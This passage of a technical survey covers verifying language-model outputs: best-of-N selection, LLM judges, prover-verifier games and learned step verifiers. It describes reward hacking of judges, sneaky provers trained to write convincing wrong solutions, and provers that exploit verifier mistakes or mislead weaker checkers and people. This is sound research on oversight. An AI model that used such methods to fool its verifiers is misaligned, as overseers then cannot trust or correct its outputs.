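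A verifier with a true soundness bound remains reliable when used to select from many candidates. If twenty repetitions reduce its error on any wrong answer to 2^-20, the chance that it accepts at least one of 1,000 wrong candidates is at most about 0.1%. Doubling the number of candidates requires only one more repetition to keep the same guarantee.

The rise and fall in the table is typical. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-N suffers from reward hacking, meaning high scores without real quality, when N is large. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves under standard assumptions that average true quality changes direction at most once as N grows. A developer with some reliably graded examples can therefore look for the turning point and set N there. *Revisiting the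 (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves a more favourable result, that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal when success is measured by how often the chosen answer beats a fresh one from the same model. The paper also introduces a variant that penalises answers the model would rarely give, and proves that its performance doesn't decline as N grows.

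Finding the right N takes data from large values of N. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proved that accuracy on each question depends on the shape of the judge's trade-off between t and f as the acceptance threshold changes. With many candidates, only the very top of the score range matters, and results with few candidates reveal little about it. The paper also showed that sampling until an answer passes a threshold is more accurate than best-of-N for the same amount of computing, though both approach the same accuracy as computing increases.

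The effect can be large on coding problems. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, write 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judge them itself. With one candidate per problem, the judge approved about 47% of programs, and 27% passed the hidden tests. When the judge could choose among 16, it approved about 88% of its choices, but only 29% passed.

Zhou then had judges write their own solution before assessing a candidate. If a judge works independently and accepts only answers identical to its own, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so f is no higher than its own error rate on those problems. On the coding problems, where the match can't be exact, writing a solution first reduced the gap between approval and real success from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters. It widened the gap slightly for Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.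 *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) reports that the same method removed the effect entirely on one coding task, but also that the judge's mistakes in its own solution carry over to its assessments.

A judge's average agreement with experts is a poor guide to how well it picks the best answer. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives the example of four candidates with true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge that gives all four the same score picks at random and gets 0.74 on average, yet it may agree well with experts overall because it can tell easy questions from hard ones. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) reports that judges of AI research agents were less accurate at picking a sound piece of work from several flawed ones than at comparing it with one flawed alternative. Some of that drop comes from having more comparisons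 to get right, since a judge that gets each comparison right 90% of the time, independently, picks the sound piece over five flawed ones only 59% of the time.

A judge that steers the work step by step has more opportunities to make errors. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that search guided this way beat plain repeated sampling with few samples but did worse with many. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* attributes such failures to small errors that grow as the text gets longer.

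Better scores do help. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that finer scales, repeated scoring and separate criteria all improve selection among long agent runs. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that quality kept rising with N when unusual answers, on which the scorer is least reliable, lost points. But a method that works on one task may not work as well on another. In Iyengar's data, picking the answer with the highest combined score from many judges gave 86–93% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for accept-or-reject voting. On GPQA it gave about 43%, worse than a single judge's verdict.

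The table compares the guarantees under each kind of error. k is the number of repetitions, and s is again the soundness error.

| Error model | What repeating the check guarantees | What happens with many candidates |
|---|---|---|
| No wrong answer ever passes (f = 0) | Nothing further is needed | Every accepted answer is right |
| The verifier's own coin tosses, with error at most s on every wrong answer | Error at most s^k, against any prover | The guarantee holds if s^k is far smaller than 1/N |
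| Independent mistakes, with accuracy above a fixed level over one half on every question | Majority error falls exponentially with k | The guarantee holds if the majority's error is far smaller than 1/N |
| Mistakes that votes share | Error may never fall below a floor | Precision has a ceiling, and choosing the top score can make results worse |
| Up to a fraction ε of wrong verdicts, placed anywhere | None for a single verdict, though the output of an ε-robust computation stays right | None |
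| Only an average error rate is known | None | None |

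## Training a model against a learned verifier

Training a model to produce answers that a learned verifier accepts shifts the model's answers toward whatever the verifier wrongly accepts. One remedy is to keep training the verifier too, on the wrong answers it accepts. Ideally, the two models end up as something like a proof system, where the model being trained is the prover and can get the verifier to accept right answers but not wrong ones.

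### The prover-verifier game

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, set this up as a game between two neural networks. The prover sees a yes-or-no question and sends one message. The verifier reads the question and the message, then gives a probability p that the answer is yes. Training adjusts each network to lower its own average loss:

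- **The verifier's loss** is −log p when the right answer is yes and −log(1 − p) when it is no, so the verifier does best by being right.
- **The prover's loss** is always −log p, so the prover does best by getting a yes, whatever the truth.

The two networks therefore cooperate when the answer is yes and compete when it is no, which mirrors completeness and soundness. But the outcome depends on which network commits to a strategy first. In the intended version, the verifier commits before it receives any question, and the prover then finds its best response. Game theorists call the result a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader picks the strategy that works best given how the follower will respond to it.

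If some available strategy is complete and sound, a verifier that adopts it makes no errors, because the prover's best response is to send valid proofs wherever they exist. A strategy that lacks either property does worse, because the prover will exploit the flaw. The equilibria are therefore exactly the complete and sound protocols. The prover's best response takes the place of "whatever the prover does" in the definition of soundness.

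Anil and colleagues showed that the other orders of play can fail:

| Order of play | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Verifier commits, then prover, with the question revealed after the verifier commits | Nothing |
| Both commit at once, before the question | The verifier ignores the prover, and neither can gain by changing alone |
| Prover commits, then verifier, then the question | The prover sends messages with no information |
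| Verifier sees the question before committing | The verifier just fixes on the right answer and learns no way of checking |

The result in the third row arises because a prover that moves first does better by being uninformative. If half the answers are yes and the messages reveal nothing, the verifier assigns yes a probability of 50% every time, and the prover's average loss is 0.69, using natural logarithms. If the messages let the verifier correctly assign yes a probability of 90% for half of the questions and 10% for the rest, the prover's average loss rises to 1.20.

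Finding the intended equilibrium takes a lot of computation, so Anil and colleagues updated the two networks in turn and then tested whether the verifier was sound. In one task, the answer depended on the colour of a small plus sign in a 10-by-10 image. The verifier could examine only part of the image, and the prover sent it a location to examine. The researchers then froze the verifier and searched for messages that would fool it, both by training the prover further and by optimising the messages directly. The verifier still accepted every true claim and rejected at least 99% of false ones. A verifier that had been trained with an always-helpful prover accepted every false claim. Anil and colleagues note that hard-to-find false proofs may still exist.

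### Solutions that a small model can check

OpenAI researchers applied the game to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024). They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family solely to reach correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

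The researchers then trained a prover and a much smaller verifier in rounds:

1. They trained the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. They trained the prover in two roles, which they assigned in the prompt. The helpful prover earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and the sneaky prover for incorrect ones that it scored highly.
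3. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training data and started again from the original models.

Over the rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and the sneaky prover needed more training to find convincing wrong solutions. By the end, the helpful prover was much more accurate than the starting model, and contractors could judge its solutions about as well as the starting model's. The helpful prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax.

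Honest solutions written for a small model to check also became easier for people to judge, even though people had taken no part in the training. But the contractors became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, which grew subtler with each round. That result comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed. If it holds up, the training also produces a model that is better at misleading people.

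Kirchner and colleagues measured the verifier's robustness by how many training steps a new sneaky prover needed to fool it. When the verifier's initial training used a hundredth of the prover's computing power, none of the three kinds of attack succeeded within 8,000 steps after the first round. When it used a thousandth, two of the three kept succeeding until the fourth round. These figures measure how much work it takes to find a false proof, but a soundness bound would also have to cover an attacker who trains for longer.

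The verifier's size relative to the prover also mattered. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. The researchers suspect that a tiny verifier can't follow the solutions and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, but they couldn't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

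Computing the rewards also required knowing the right answer to every training problem. A developer has no such answers for the lease memo's advice, and would have to hope that a model trained on mathematics also writes checkable legal arguments, which Kirchner and colleagues did not test.

### Separating the solver from the explainer

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, reported 60% accuracy for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness. To try to avoid this loss, they kept a solver trained for correctness fixed and used a second model, the translator, to rewrite its solutions for the verifier. A sneaky translator is given the right answer and produces an argument for a different one. Kim and Lee proved that in the verifier-first equilibria of this game, the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the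 verifier is complete and sound.

They tested the method on school mathematics with small models, using Llama-2-7B for the solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier:

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover trained in the original game | 22.3% |

The solver's accuracy with its translator is unsurprising, because the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee did not test with people whether the translations are easier to check, which is what matters. They report only that the translations generally became shorter and more structured. They also suggest that the single prover may have scored badly partly because it could not reason before writing its proof.

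A faithful translator also has to produce arguments for the solver's wrong answers, which were 43% of the total here. The user therefore depends on the verifier to reject those arguments. The verifier would do so at equilibrium, but Kim and Lee report only two rounds of training.

Dividing the work between a solver and a translator also means developers don't have to train the solver's reasoning to look convincing, which Kirchner and colleagues warned might teach the model to hide its intentions. The translation may then differ from how the solver reached its answer, but this doesn't matter to a user who only needs to know whether the answer is right.

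### Questioning a model without training it

Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, tested a similar exchange between existing models without further training. The prover chooses an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five specific claims. The verifier accepts the argument, rejects it, or challenges the claim it finds most doubtful. The exchange can last up to 12 turns. The system treats an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changes it.

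The table gives results for the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond and for 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam where GPT-5.5 was the prover.

| Questions | Prover and verifier | Share marked reliable | Marked answers that were right | Other answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
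| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |

In the last row, the answers marked reliable were right less often than the others. Sedoc and colleagues think Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. They describe the disappearance of the gap between the two accuracies as a warning that users can detect without knowing the right answers. But somebody has to know the right answers to calculate the gap.

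On GPQA Diamond, a simpler method worked at least as well for Sonnet. Sampling eight answers and keeping only unanimous ones covered 72% of questions and was right on 91.5% of them, but it took eight model calls per question instead of about three. The two methods catch different errors. When the researchers required Haiku to challenge every argument at least once, the exchange flagged 8 of the 12 unanimous answers that were wrong, but also 27 that were right.

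Sedoc and colleagues state that the formal guarantees of interactive proofs do not transfer to their system, which also assumes that the prover honestly defends its best answer. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) write that a guarantee would require a known limit on how often a check passes a false claim, and that this limit must hold for every prover strategy and after any prior conversation. A randomly chosen comparison between a conference schedule and fixed records has such a limit, but a language model that judges arguments does not, because a prover could exploit its biases, such as a preference for longer answers.

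Even with such checks, a longer review is more likely to reject a true claim. If each check exposes a false claim at least half the time, a false claim passes seven checks less than 1% of the time. If an honest model and its human reviewer together complete each check without a mistake 98% of the time, a true claim passes all seven about 87% of the time.

### Learning to check one step at a time

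Developers can also train a model to grade proofs and then grade that model's reports, as Shao and colleagues did in 2025. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) says learned verifiers were integral to the gold-level performance of Shao and colleagues' system at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A second grader may catch the first one's mistakes, but if it is also a learned judge, it has no proved error bound either.

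Balcan and colleagues asked what one can prove about a learned verifier. Theirs reads a problem and the start of a solution, and decides whether the latest step is valid, assuming that the earlier steps are. During training it receives one solution at a time, in an order that an opponent may choose. It names the first faulty step or says that there is none, and an expert then reveals the truth. The verifier can make two kinds of mistake:

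- **A soundness mistake** is naming a step after the first faulty one, or missing the fault altogether.
- **A completeness mistake** is rejecting a valid step before any fault has occurred.

The central assumption is that some verifier in a known set of candidates always agrees with the expert. If the set is finite, the learner can follow the majority of the candidates that have been right so far. Each mistake eliminates at least half of those candidates, so with a million candidates the learner makes at most 19 mistakes.

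A learner that must never make a soundness mistake can make far more mistakes in total. It has to reject a step whenever any remaining candidate rejects it, and each wrong rejection may eliminate only one candidate. Suppose a million candidates each reject a different one of a million steps and accept the rest. The learner can then make 999,999 mistakes before it identifies the right candidate. If it is allowed one soundness mistake, it can accept everything until the expert corrects it, and that correction reveals the faulty step. In general, with n candidates and k permitted soundness mistakes, the worst-case total number of mistakes grows no faster than n^(1/(k+1)).

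These bounds for finite sets are of little use for neural networks. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so the majority bound allows up to 16 billion mistakes, and there are far too many settings to compute the majority vote.

The paper also shows how a step-by-step verifier can improve a weak model. Suppose a model always has at least a 50% chance of writing a valid next step when its earlier steps are correct. A 20-step solution may be entirely correct only about once in a million attempts. With a perfect verifier, the system can resample each step until a candidate passes. If it allows 16 tries per step, it writes at most 320 candidate steps and completes a correct solution more than 99.9% of the time, provided that every valid step also makes progress towards the answer.

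With a learned verifier, the system returns either a complete solution or "I don't know". Balcan and colleagues prove that, with enough labelled training problems, the system's probability of returning a wrong solution to a new problem is at most a chosen level. That probability is an average over randomly drawn problems, so the system could still return a wrong solution every time it is given a particular rare problem.

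### What a trained prover would break

The guarantee for new problems holds only if the model that writes the steps stays fixed. The model may react to the verifier's verdicts within a problem, but it must not carry anything over to the next one. Training the model against the verifier breaks this assumption because it changes which steps the model proposes. If the verifier accepts a false step that the original model almost never wrote, the trained model may learn to use it routinely.

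The problems must also keep coming from the same distribution. A prover that can choose its own problems, as an automated researcher might, could pick the ones the verifier judges wrongly.

The limit on the total number of mistakes still holds, because it applies to any sequence of solutions. The prover can cause only a fixed number of soundness mistakes, however it changes, as long as the expert keeps correcting the verifier. But someone would then have to check every solution, which is the work learned verifiers are meant to save. Once the corrections stop, the prover can exploit the same mistake any number of times.

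A verifier that accepts a step only when every remaining candidate accepts it stays sound against any prover, even after the corrections stop. This guarantee depends on the assumption that one of the candidates is always right. In legal advice, lawyers may disagree about which steps are valid, so there may be no consistent expert for any candidate to match. Self-proving models avoid this problem by using a fixed, exact verifier.

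Even a model that never changes can cause problems for a learned verifier if its next steps depend on the verifier's verdicts. Balcan and colleagues construct a model that often proposes a particular false step after the verifier wrongly rejects a valid one, but rarely does so otherwise. Recordings of this model working with a perfect verifier contain no wrong rejections, so they almost never show the false step. A verifier trained only on these recordings must either reject many valid steps or accept false ones far more often than a verifier trained on the consequences of its own mistakes.

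### Aiming at the worst case

Anil and colleagues' game minimises average loss, while soundness limits the worst case. A verifier that reliably accepts one rare false claim is therefore unsound, but its average loss can still be low.

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) showed in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that the equilibria of Anil and colleagues' game no longer match proof systems when the restrictions on the players' strategies are removed. They replaced the average losses with worst-case ones and let the players exchange several messages. In the new game, the verifier's loss is its highest error rate on any true claim plus its highest error rate on any false one. The prover's loss is the first of these minus the second. They proved that the approximate verifier-first equilibria of this game are exactly the valid interactive proofs, provided one exists for the problem.

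Nobody can test the verifier on every claim, so another version of the game adds a third player, an adversary that searches for one true claim and one false claim on which the verifier does worst. With a perfect adversary, this version has the same equilibria as the original game. A trained adversary gives only an approximation, because it may miss claims on which the verifier errs.

The experiments were further from the theory. Hammond and Adam-Day used GPT-4o as the prover and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier to judge whether Python programs met their specifications. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug, typically made by changing about seven characters. Multi-message protocols with one or two provers improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. To approximate the worst case, they ran the verifier ten times on each program and counted the programs it misjudged every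 time. Most protocols reduced that number, and debate did particularly well after a change to the training method. But the experiments did not use the adversary, so this measure covers only the bugs that GPT-4o-mini had inserted.

Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating their methods, in their current form, as a guarantee of safety. They also point out that this kind of training at least partly teaches a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, and that this skill could carry over to manipulating people.
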